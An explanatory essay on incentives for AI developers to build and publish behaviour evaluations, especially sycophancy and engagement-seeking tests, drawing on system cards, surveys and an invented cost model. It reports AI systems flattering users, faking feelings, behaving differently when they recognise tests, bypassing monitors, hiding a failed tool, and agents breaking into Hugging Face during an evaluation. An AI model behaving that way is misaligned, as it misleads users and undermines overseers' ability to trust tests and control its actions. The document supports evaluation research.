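# Incentives for AI Developers to Build Behaviour Evaluations Such as Sycophancy Tests

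## What behaviour evaluations measure and who builds them

A behaviour evaluation, also called a propensity evaluation, measures what an artificial intelligence (AI) model tends to do across a range of situations. It differs from a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do at its best, such as writing working code or answering science questions. Developers and outside researchers apply both kinds mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

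*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it *tends* to do. Behaviour evaluations measure propensities. Suppose a user gives a chatbot a business plan whose revenue forecast counts the same customers twice. A capability evaluation tests whether the model can find the error when asked to look for one. A behaviour evaluation tests whether the model mentions the error when the user writes that they are proud of the plan, have just resigned from their job and want help with the cover page. A model that always finds the error when asked may still not mention it to this user.

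The same questions can be used to measure both capability and behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how well language models predict their own behaviour, used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. The capability score was each model's accuracy on 20 questions per subject. For the behaviour score, a simulated user insisted that a different option was correct, and the study measured the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned. A model's knowledge can affect this second score. Some initially correct answers are lucky guesses, and it is reasonable to give up a guess when someone objects, so a model that knows less may look more pliable than it is.

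More capability almost always helps with a task, but more of a tendency may not. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put this difference into mathematical form. They began with a standard model from the statistics of examinations, in which the probability of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the ability of the test taker, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is the logistic function, a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. For a tendency, they replaced the single threshold b with a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

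P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

The factor A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. Success is now likely only inside a band. In the paper's example, the aim is to choose whichever of two pots, one red and one blue, holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the band is wider and a stronger preference for red does no harm. Similarly, a model too high on the sycophancy scale endorses the double-counted forecast, and one too low disputes sound forecasts.

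Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the method on four tendencies (colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge) in six families of models. Their estimates of these tendencies from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone. But the researchers had deliberately pushed the models towards one end or the other of each tendency, so the result is better evidence that such a test can detect a deliberate shift than that it can distinguish two commercial models whose tendencies differ slightly.

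### Sycophancy and engagement-seeking

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Engagement-seeking is behaviour that prolongs use or encourages return visits without serving the user's purpose. The two often occur together, because people like to return to an assistant that flatters them, but either can occur alone.

A test for either sycophancy or engagement-seeking would miss the other, because each can occur alone. A chatbot that calls the flawed business plan excellent, fixes the cover page and ends the exchange is sycophantic but does nothing to prolong use. Another chatbot might candidly point out the double counting at once, but seek engagement by ending every message with a promise to reveal one more surprising weakness if the user continues.

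Researchers have begun to test for behaviour close to engagement-seeking. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter by evaluation researchers, describes EUDAIMONIA, a benchmark that grades 22 models on how well they avoid acting like a clingy companion. Violations include faking feelings, inventing a personal history and promising always to be there. Models given more time to reason before replying fabricated more and disclosed less often that they were AI, which is evidence against assuming that behaviour improves with capability. The newsletter also reports a preprint that divides sycophancy into several distinct tendencies, and researchers still dispute what the term covers.

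### The form of a behaviour score

Most behaviour scores have the same general form. The tester chooses a distribution D of situations, puts the model into each one and has a judge J score the response. The judge may be a person, but is usually another language model with written criteria. The behaviour score is the average of J over D:

S(M) = average of J(x, y), where x is a situation drawn from D and y is the response of model M to x.

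If J is 1 when the response shows the behaviour and 0 when it does not, S is the rate of the behaviour. S depends on three things in the formula, only one of which is the model.

Take an invented test of 200 prompts, with two sorts of situation. In a fact prompt, the user states something false in passing. In a pride prompt, the user shows off a piece of work that contains an error. The judge scores 1 whenever the model fails to mention the mistake. Model A stays silent on 10% of fact prompts and 60% of pride prompts. Model B stays silent on 30% of fact prompts and 40% of pride prompts. With 100 prompts of each sort, Model A stays silent 10 + 60 = 70 times out of 200, a score of 35%. Other mixes give other scores:

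| Mix of the 200 prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 160 fact, 40 pride | 20% | 32% |
| 100 fact, 100 pride | 35% | 35% |
| 40 fact, 160 pride | 50% | 38% |

The two models are the same in every row. Model A is the better of the two in the top row, equal in the middle and worse at the bottom, so a developer that could choose the mix of prompts could decide which model ranks higher. The margin of error for Model A on the balanced mix is only about six percentage points either way, so the choice of prompts affects the result more than chance does here. The score also depends on the judge. Suppose that in reply to 15 of the 100 pride prompts, Model A mentions the error only in the last line, after a paragraph of praise. A stricter judge would count those replies as failures, and the balanced score would rise from 35% to 42.5%.

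An OpenAI study shows how much the choice of D can matter in practice. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (LessWrong, June 2026), Korbak, Williams and colleagues replayed earlier user conversations with a new model in place of the old one, and used its replies to forecast how often various undesired behaviours would occur after release. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts, which is little better than chance. Challenging prompts can still uncover rare failures, but they are a poor guide to how common a behaviour will be. The replay method also requires user conversations, which developers have and outside testers generally lack.

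Capability scores also depend on the mix of questions. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind found about 740 near-duplicate questions in MMLU, which distort a plain average. Behaviour evaluations more often lack an answer key. *toward a public science of model behavior*, an essay from the non-profit research lab Transluce, notes that a capability evaluation often has a correct answer by construction, whereas a behaviour evaluation generally needs a rubric to define the behaviour and an AI judge to apply it. The judge may be biased. In EUDAIMONIA, a Claude model judged every violation, and Claude models came first in four of the nine categories. The ranking alone cannot show whether they behaved better or the judge shared their idea of good conduct.

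A behaviour score can also mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves better in it than it does with users, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. *When can we trust model evaluations?* lists "no evaluation gaming" as the condition for trusting a test that simply runs a model on a set of prompts.

### How models acquire tendencies, and who tests for them

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. The resulting model can continue a document but is not yet a useful assistant. Next, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a score r. Usually, the predicted probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function,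 so a larger gap in r means a more confident prediction. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores.

The procedure rewards the responses that raters prefer. A rater who checks the forecast in the business plan will prefer the response that finds the double counting. One who reads quickly, or who wrote the plan, may prefer the compliment, and the reward model learns from both. Human ratings can therefore reduce sycophancy or increase it, depending on who rates and how carefully. Developers also train on written principles and on tasks that a computer can check. Training can still produce a tendency that nobody chose, as with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

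When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, its own report on the model's tests and safeguards. Some developers call this a model card or model report. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, observe that most developers of the most advanced models publish safety evaluations this way, and that this helps outsiders review the methods. According to the Transluce essay, methods vary substantially between cards, and the cards rarely contain enough information to hold a developer to account.

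A first-party evaluation is one that the developer runs and reports. All others are third-party, and they come from several kinds of organisation. Academics such as Romero-Alvarado's team, based mostly in Valencia and Cambridge, devise methods and benchmarks. The non-profit Transluce builds tools for studying AI systems and says in its entry on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page that it uses them to "set industry standards for evaluation". Some companies sell testing as a service, and others test models before buying them.

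Governments have institutes that evaluate models, chiefly the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. AISI, for example, has tested whether models working as coding agents in a real codebase sabotage AI safety research. Anyone with an account can test a released chatbot, but testing before release requires the developer's consent. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and notes that companies have no obligation to act on such testers' findings.

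### The argument that developers underinvest

Some AI safety researchers argue that this division of labour leaves a gap. They start with capability evaluations, which developers have good reason to build for themselves. To find the most a model can do, a tester has to write software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, and that software also helps the developer build a better product. Accurate scores also speed up research by showing which changes to the model worked. An outsider who builds another capability evaluation therefore adds little that the developer would not have built anyway, and may hasten the growth of capabilities that worry safety researchers.

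On this view, behaviour evaluations lack that support for one of two reasons. Some can expose a conflict between developer and user. A test might show that a chatbot keeps people talking long after it has met their need, and that the developer profits from the extra use. Publishing the result would help users choose a different product, and the developer would lose business. Others concern risks that have little to do with profit, such as a model's tendency to acquire more power than a task requires. The developer has no particular reason to hide these results, but it also has little commercial reason to pay for a thorough test. The proponents conclude that outsiders should build these evaluations and publish the results, since no developer wants its model to be publicly ranked as the most sycophantic.

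The field's usual vocabulary makes it easy to overlook the conflict between developer and user. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a misaligned system as one whose behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. That definition works well when developers and users intend the same thing, but their intentions may differ on engagement-seeking.

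In its essay, Transluce makes a similar recommendation for different reasons. It argues that public capability benchmarks let outsiders check developers' claims and give developers a target to compete on, and that shared public measurements of behaviour could do the same. Transluce builds tools for such measurements, so it has an interest in this conclusion, much as developers have an interest in the view that their own testing is enough.

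Underinvestment here means that a developer builds fewer or weaker behaviour evaluations than their total benefit would justify, because the developer pays for them while much of the benefit goes to users and the public. The argument that developers underinvest depends on several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

1. Developers test capability more readily than behaviour. What they publish bears on this directly, but a developer may also run tests that it never reports.
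2. Capability evaluations repay their cost to the developer in a way that behaviour evaluations do not. Lambert, in *Lecture 12*, of a course on training language models, gives a reason for doubt. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex appeared in the same week of February 2026, the differences in their headline benchmark scores were tiny, and what separated them in use included their behaviour over long tasks. If customers choose on behaviour, developers have a commercial reason to measure it.
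3. Some behaviour that is bad for users earns the developer money. This requires evidence that users reward flattery or engagement-seeking with higher ratings, longer use or paid subscriptions, and that they go on doing so once the novelty has worn off.
4. Where such a conflict exists, it leads developers to test less. It might instead lead them to test privately and keep the result to themselves, or to publish the result and leave the product as it is. A company that profits from a behaviour can still want an accurate measure of it, if only to know how much it may have to answer for in court.
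5. Developers neglect behaviours that are remote from profit. Extensive first-party testing for sabotage or power-seeking would count against this claim, and so would laws that attach a cost to skipping such tests.
6. Outsiders can build behaviour evaluations good enough to fill the gap, despite having less access to unreleased models and to real conversations.
7. Publishing a behaviour score changes the behaviour. The proponents' reasoning is that capabilities will rise whatever outsiders measure, whereas the pressures of training pull sycophancy in both directions, so that a modest push could decide the outcome. A developer might, however, train its model to do well on the published prompts and change little else. To tell the two apart, a tester would need situations that the developer has not seen.

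## What developers test and publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish behaviour evaluations with their current models. Companies differ in which behaviours they test, how much they disclose about their methods, and whether a bad result can delay a release. For most other developers, the best evidence is a survey that ended in October 2025 and is only indirectly relevant to sycophancy.

### A survey of release reports

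*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. The researchers collected this material between July and October 2025 and published the paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

The survey covers seven kinds of social impact: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. It does not cover sycophancy or engagement-seeking. Several of the seven, such as environmental impact and working conditions, concern a company's operations rather than a model's behaviour. Bias and sensitive content are closest to sycophancy, because testing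 for them means prompting the model and judging what it writes.

Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 on each kind of impact. A report got 0 if it described no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention ("We check for X"), 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. The scale measures detail rather than quality, so a developer could get a 3 for a poor test if it described the test fully, or a 0 for an excellent test that it did not report.

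First-party reports scored 0.77 on average and third-party sources scored 2.64, and a regression found the same gap for all seven kinds of impact. The first-party average seems to include material that developers published after release, because release reports alone would average less than 0.77. On those reports, companies averaged 0.56 and academic developers, the highest-scoring group, averaged 0.77.

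Part of the gap comes from how the team found its sources. It searched for third-party papers and leaderboards by topic, so a paper on bias was included because it evaluated bias, while release reports were included even if they covered none of the seven topics. An academic paper about one evaluation also has more room to explain its method than a release report covering dozens. The average of 2.64 therefore reflects how thoroughly outsiders describe the tests they run, not how much of the seven topics those tests cover.

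The averages for individual developers differ widely:

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | All seven kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.51 |
| Z.ai | 0.29 | 1.43 | 0.29 |

The last column doesn't reliably show which developers test behaviour. Anthropic ranks below DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, mainly because Anthropic disclosed almost nothing about privacy, emissions or costs, while DeepSeek scored 1.4 on financial costs. Anthropic scored higher on bias and sensitive content. The figures also don't show whether Google, Meta or the Chinese developers test for sycophancy.

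Some companies came to disclose less over time. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early OPT and Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release, and Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. Across all developers, environmental reporting fell most clearly, from an average of 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Bias reporting was more erratic, falling from an average of 0.94 in early 2024 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rising to 1.09 in the third. The survey included only 11 models that quarter, so a few releases from more forthcoming companies could account for the rise.

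The team also held ten interviews in September 2025 to find out why developers report what they do, speaking with people involved in developing or evaluating models at for-profit and non-profit organisations. One interviewee from a company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said companies play down bias in the current political climate. Asked about environmental impact, another said companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything".

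The interviews also contain evidence that fear of embarrassment can lead to more testing. Sensitive content was the most consistently reported of the seven, and one interviewee explained that firms worry about their reputation and already treat toxic output as a corporate risk. Carbon emissions can also embarrass a company, but outsiders cannot measure a data centre's emissions without the company's help. Any user can post a screenshot of a toxic reply, so a company gains little from ignoring the problem. By this reasoning, sycophancy should be more like toxicity than emissions, provided that users recognise flattery.

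Some gaps had practical causes rather than a wish to hide something. Interviewees also complained of a lack of meaningful tests, the time needed to design new ones and a shortage of staff. Ten anonymous interviews can show that these reasons exist but not how common they are.

The survey is also limited as evidence for underinvestment because it did not score capability evaluations and so does not directly compare the two kinds of test. It also left out reports of joint testing with outside evaluators such as the UK's AISI and Apollo Research, because these covered subjects outside the seven. Some of the most relevant behaviour evaluations, including tests for deception and sabotage, come from such joint work.

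### Emotional reliance in OpenAI's cards

OpenAI has a test for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot or attachment to it. This overlaps with engagement-seeking, since a user who depends on a chatbot keeps coming back. OpenAI created the test after launching GPT-5 in August 2025, for an October update to ChatGPT's default model. For the same update, it also created a test for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

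OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test built from deliberately difficult prompts, based on cases that existing models were handling badly. A language model judges whether each response breaks OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance, and the score is the share of responses that do not. OpenAI later applied the test to the August model, which scored 0.507, against 0.976 for the October update. Because the prompts were chosen for their difficulty, a low score for the older model was to be expected and does not mean that the model fostered dependence in half of its emotional conversations.

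OpenAI has kept the test and extended it. A simulated user now holds a long conversation with the model and reacts to its replies. The score is the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy. The longer format suits the subject because dependence usually builds up over many exchanges, and the model's early replies affect what the user says next.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the models that ChatGPT received in August, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, both include this version. Emotional reliance is also one of six categories in Astra's separate tests for users under 18. OpenAI sets stricter limits for these users. It trains the model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real-world relationships, and ChatGPT prompts them to take breaks during long sessions. The October cards, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026)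 and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), still list the simulated mental-health conversations in their contents.

The test covers only the conduct that OpenAI's policy forbids. A chatbot that praises the business plan with the double-counted revenue would pass, because such flattery is not emotional reliance. One that ends each message by promising another surprising weakness would probably pass too. The Astra card's sections on model safety, health, factual errors and alignment contain no separate score for sycophancy or for how often the model tries to prolong a conversation.

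OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most evaluations of AI in mental health have focused on emergencies, which leaves ordinary conversations about stress or a difficult relationship poorly understood. OpenAI built the benchmark with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and released it openly, and the October cards include it. Everyday conversations also give a model many opportunities to tell users what they want to hear.

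### Sycophancy in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes sycophancy results in its alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to show whether the model's conduct matches the company's intentions. Anthropic found less sycophancy than in the previous Sonnet model. The card also reports on "wet blanket" responses, which err in the opposite direction. Reporting both matters because a developer could lower its sycophancy score by training a model to find fault with everything.

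The company has also measured sycophancy in real conversations, as part of a study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, quotes the main results. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude would push back, hold its position when challenged, give only as much praise as was deserved and speak frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

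Anthropic published, without waiting for an outsider to find it, that its model was sycophantic in a quarter of conversations about relationships, which is evidence that developers do not always hide unflattering results. The study also avoids a weakness of most behaviour scores, because the situations and their mix came from real users rather than testers. However, outsiders cannot repeat it without access to the conversations, and Anthropic decided what would count as sycophancy. A classifier that checks for a willingness to push back may also miss subtler flattery, such as answering only the convenient part of a question.

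Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, also reports results on the related subjects of user wellbeing, child safety and mental health. It describes the child safety and mental health results as comparable with the previous Opus model's.

### Whether a bad score can hold up a release

Developers have written rules that attach consequences to the results of dangerous-capability tests. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model that reaches "High" or "Critical" capability must have stronger safeguards. In the August card, for example, OpenAI reported that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded indicative thresholds on three of four biology tests, and it treated the model as High capability.

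These rules leave room for judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review of Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data on biological risk and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold. He asks what score would have been high enough. Developers can also still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI released Astra, which reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, with additional safeguards.

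Some behaviour evaluations can block a model's deployment. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that Astra had to pass before it could be used more widely inside the company. The company tightened its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Tests of users' wellbeing seem to have less influence on release decisions. OpenAI released the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol even though it did worse than its predecessor on self-harm in the simulated conversations, by a statistically significant margin. The company said that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and promised to investigate why the results differed. The decision is defensible, because difficult prompts were a poor predictor of real behaviour in OpenAI's study of replayed conversations. But OpenAI gave no figures for the user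 trials, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were large enough to detect a rare and serious failure.

Other releases followed the same pattern. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 even though it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the company's comparison of agents. The test left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, which may explain why the company accepted the result.

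The table sets out the tests closest to sycophancy and engagement-seeking, with OpenAI's alignment tests for comparison.

| Source | Behaviour | Method | Bearing on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Emotional reliance | Difficult prompts with a language model as judge | OpenAI published the scores 24 days after deploying the update |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Emotional reliance, self-harm | Long conversations with a simulated user | OpenAI released the model despite a worse self-harm score |
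| OpenAI, September 2026 | Emotional reliance, with separate tests for under-18s | Simulated conversations and difficult examples from real use | Scores improved, so the release did not test the rule |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Obeying restrictions, honest reporting | Simulated workplaces and replayed coding tasks | Alignment tests could block use inside the company |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Sycophancy and "wet blanket" responses | Part of the alignment assessment | Sycophancy had fallen, so the release did not test the rule |
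| Willison, quoting Anthropic, 2026 | Sycophancy | Classifier applied to real conversations | The study was separate from any release |

None of these tests directly measures engagement-seeking, such as how often a model ends a finished task by giving the user a reason to keep talking. Tests of emotional reliance come closest.

### How much space capability takes up

Launch announcements put capability first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) covers performance, coding, cybersecurity and science before safety and alignment. Its opening examples include two solved problems in black-hole physics and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 30 hours. Buyers will read this page more often than the system card, but it gives them little help comparing how models treat users.

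System cards are more balanced. The detailed part of the Astra card starts with how the model handles unsafe requests, then covers jailbreaks, health, factual errors and alignment. OpenAI changed the order two months later in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which puts biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities near the front, followed by safeguards, then behaviour and alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists seven main findings from the card's overview. Two are about reaching new levels of capability, and the others are about alignment, resistance to jailbreaks, evaluation awareness, evading monitors and protection against copying. The list does not include flattery or emotional reliance.

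Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 also starts with dangerous capabilities and cybersecurity, followed by chapters on safeguards, agent safety and alignment. In his review of the card, Mowshowitz gives 19 of his 37 headings to the alignment chapter. He skips whatever has not changed, so the count reflects how much he found new, not the chapter's length. That much new material on alignment suggests that Anthropic tests more than what its model can do.

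The capability sections of a system card mostly deal with dangers, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers use these tests to decide on safeguards, and the results do little to sell the model, unlike the coding and science scores that attract customers. A long capability section is therefore weak evidence that commercial motives have crowded out behaviour evaluations.

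Developers also run the two kinds of test under different conditions. In the August card, OpenAI tested safety at the lowest reasoning setting, where the model thinks least before it replies, because most people use ChatGPT that way. It tested capability at the highest setting to find the most the model could do. These settings suit the purpose of each test, but the safety results don't show how the model behaves towards people who choose a higher setting.

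Most of the alignment tests in the Astra card check whether an agent obeys restrictions and reports its work honestly. One begins just after a monitoring program has blocked the agent's command, and the agent fails if it tries a similar command or bypasses the monitor. In another, the agent gets extremely hard hacking exercises, with an easier prize placed in nearby systems that it has no permission to attack. In a simpler test, the search tool the agent needs is not working, and the judge checks whether the agent says so in its final message. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra and used a monitor to flag serious misconduct. The monitor flagged 34 cases for Astra and 73 for the previous model.

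These tests are some evidence against the claim that developers neglect behaviours that have little to do with profit, but they are not conclusive. A company that wants businesses to trust its agents with their files has a commercial reason to test whether those agents bypass access controls. OpenAI also built the hacking test only after the Hugging Face incident, which suggests that a public failure can strengthen a weak incentive. A thorough test for a risk that no customer had noticed and no incident had exposed would be better evidence.

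The broken-search test measures something close to sycophancy, since a model that hides a failed search gives the user a more welcome answer than the truth. The developer and customer have the same interest here, because a customer who relies on an agent wants to know when it has failed. That may explain why cards report this kind of dishonesty in detail and say less about flattery, which users may enjoy. Another possible explanation is that dishonesty about a task is easier to score, because the tester knows the search tool was broken.

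### Why a result may be missing

When a system card contains no score for a behaviour, the developer may not have run a test, or may have run one and kept the result private. The survey by Reuel and colleagues gives both cases a 0. The difference matters for the underinvestment argument, because a company that withholds a result has already paid for the test but lacks a reason to publish.

OpenAI did not at first test its models for emotional reliance, although ChatGPT had handled conversations involving it for years and the company had the data to build a test.

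Withheld results are harder to identify, because an outsider can't distinguish them from tests that were never run. OpenAI's trials of GPT-5.6 with real users are a partial example, since the company disclosed its conclusion but not the numbers. The interviewee who described companies' silence on emissions was talking about deliberate omission, and a company could also deliberately omit a poor sycophancy score. The cards contain no direct evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has done so.

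A developer can also publish a result with too little detail for readers to interpret it. Anthropic reports in the Fable 5.2 card that in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural tests, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected what it did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

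Publishing more detail cannot always make up for a limited test. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. In about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, the model mentioned that it was being evaluated. OpenAI's card for Astra includes these details and Apollo's view that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Readers can see that the test shows little, but they would need a longer or more realistic test to learn more.

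Developers share some otherwise private information with outside testers. For an evaluation published in August 2026, Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in a mental health crisis and 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how real people seek mental health support from ChatGPT and Claude, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic.

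## Why capability tests repay their cost

A developer can use the same capability score to guide its research, advertise a model, persuade investors and decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards. For example, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model it launched on 9 November 2026, compares the model with its predecessor and its rivals on 14 tests, all of them measuring capabilities such as coding, science and office work. Safety results are in the system card instead.

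### What a coding score is worth

One of the 14 is FrontierCode 2.0, built by the coding company Cognition. It measures how often a model's change to a real open-source program is good enough for the project to accept. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, compared with 32.4% for Fable 5.1, 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

A capability score can guide research, and it can also show which settings are worth paying for. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that at maximum effort, Fable's average cost per FrontierCode task rose to $44.70 and its score was lower than at a cheaper setting. A company that knows this can steer customers away from the expensive setting. AI agents can also use scores as targets. Anthropic recommends Fable for research in which it repeatedly tries a change, measures the effect and improves on it. An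 agent could work on a behaviour score in the same way if the developer had one it trusted.

Buyers can combine a coding score with a price. Franzen suggests that the most useful number for engineering teams is $6.72, the average cost of a FrontierCode task with Fable at high effort. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token (the small unit of text developers charge for) as Fable, but it averaged $12.82 per task at maximum effort for nearly the same score. A manager can compare these figures with an engineer's wages. Few managers could estimate how much their company would gain if a chatbot praised fewer bad business plans.

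Coding scores also make good advertising. Franzen counts 15 lines of results in Anthropic's comparison, and one of the new Claude models leads on 13 of them. Anthropic chose the tests, and the conditions were not always equal. On FrontierCode, for example, Fable ran at a very high effort setting and Carbon at a medium one. But Anthropic also published the result of a business automation test that Carbon won by 53.9% to 51.4%. One loss among 15 results does a developer little harm and may make the wins more believable.

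Benchmarks are only part of what sells a model to businesses. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 decision makers in which the leading measures of success with AI were productivity (55%) and cost reduction (51%). The firm also finds that business buyers are paying more attention to reliability and security. This makes tests of whether an agent admits failure more valuable to developers, but adds less to the value of tests for flattery.

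Investors use coding scores too, though with reservations. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the investment research firm PitchBook, gives Anthropic 9.0 out of 10 for its ability to hold off competitors. Rolfes first cites Claude Opus 4.8's score of 69.2% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But Rolfes gives more weight to how deeply customers have built Anthropic's coding product into their systems, and estimates that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to 12 months. None of the scorecard's five dimensions directly covers how a model treats its users.

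A capability score can also trigger safety measures. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the company's coding benchmark as part of its work on the Preparedness Framework. At the time, the ability to complete software tasks without help was a key component of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. The commercial and safety uses give the developer conflicting incentives, since a high score attracts customers while a low one could spare it the cost of safeguards. Errors in the test matter for both uses. If a test rejects correct solutions, the model looks less capable than it is, and the developer may add safeguards too late.

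### A rule for deciding whether to build a test

These returns can be put into a simple rule. A developer builds a test when

D + V > C + L.

D is the decision value, meaning what the developer gains by making better choices about research, safeguards and release. V is the sales value, including the effect on investors. C is the cost of building and running the test. L is the expected loss from a bad result, which is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do to the developer. This harm includes any additional lost customers or legal exposure that the test causes. A published sycophancy score adds less harm if users would notice the flattery anyway.

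The following figures are invented. Suppose a coding test has a 10% chance of a bad result that would cost the developer $4 million, so the expected loss, L, is $0.4 million. A sycophancy test has a 25% chance of a bad result that would cost $8 million if published, so L is $2 million. A bad sycophancy result would cost more because the developer would have to choose between an embarrassing score and a change that might reduce the use of its product.

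| | Coding test, published | Sycophancy test, published | Sycophancy test, kept private | Sycophancy test, published only if good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision value (D) | 6.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Sales value (V) | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cost (C) | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected loss (L) | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Net return | +7.6 | −1.2 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

The coding test is worth building even if it has no sales value, because its decision value alone exceeds the cost and the expected loss. For the sycophancy test, the expected loss makes building the test and publishing the result unprofitable. Without that loss, the developer would gain $0.8 million. With it, the developer would lose $0.4 million by publishing even if the test were free.

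Keeping the result private removes most of the loss. The last two columns assume a 10% chance that a bad result leaks, and that a leaked result costs $12 million because the developer also appears to have hidden it. The expected loss is then 25% × 10% × $12 million = $0.3 million. The private test just pays for itself, and the developer gains more by publishing the result only if it is good. In this example, fear of a bad score discourages publication more than it discourages testing. Selective publication would be less attractive if buyers treated a missing score as a bad sign, but they can do so only if they expect a score.

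The result also depends on how confident the developer is of a good score. If the chance of a bad sycophancy score were below 10%, the expected loss would be less than $0.8 million and publishing every result would be profitable. A developer that had already reduced sycophancy would therefore have more reason to report its score, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 5.

A higher decision value (D) could have the same effect. If the sycophancy test also gave the developer a 10% chance of avoiding a failed launch that would cost it $30 million, D would rise by $3 million and the published test would return $1.8 million. Whether developers underinvest therefore depends partly on how much they expect a flattering model to cost them, and on whether flattery brings in enough revenue to offset that cost.

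### What users and the public gain

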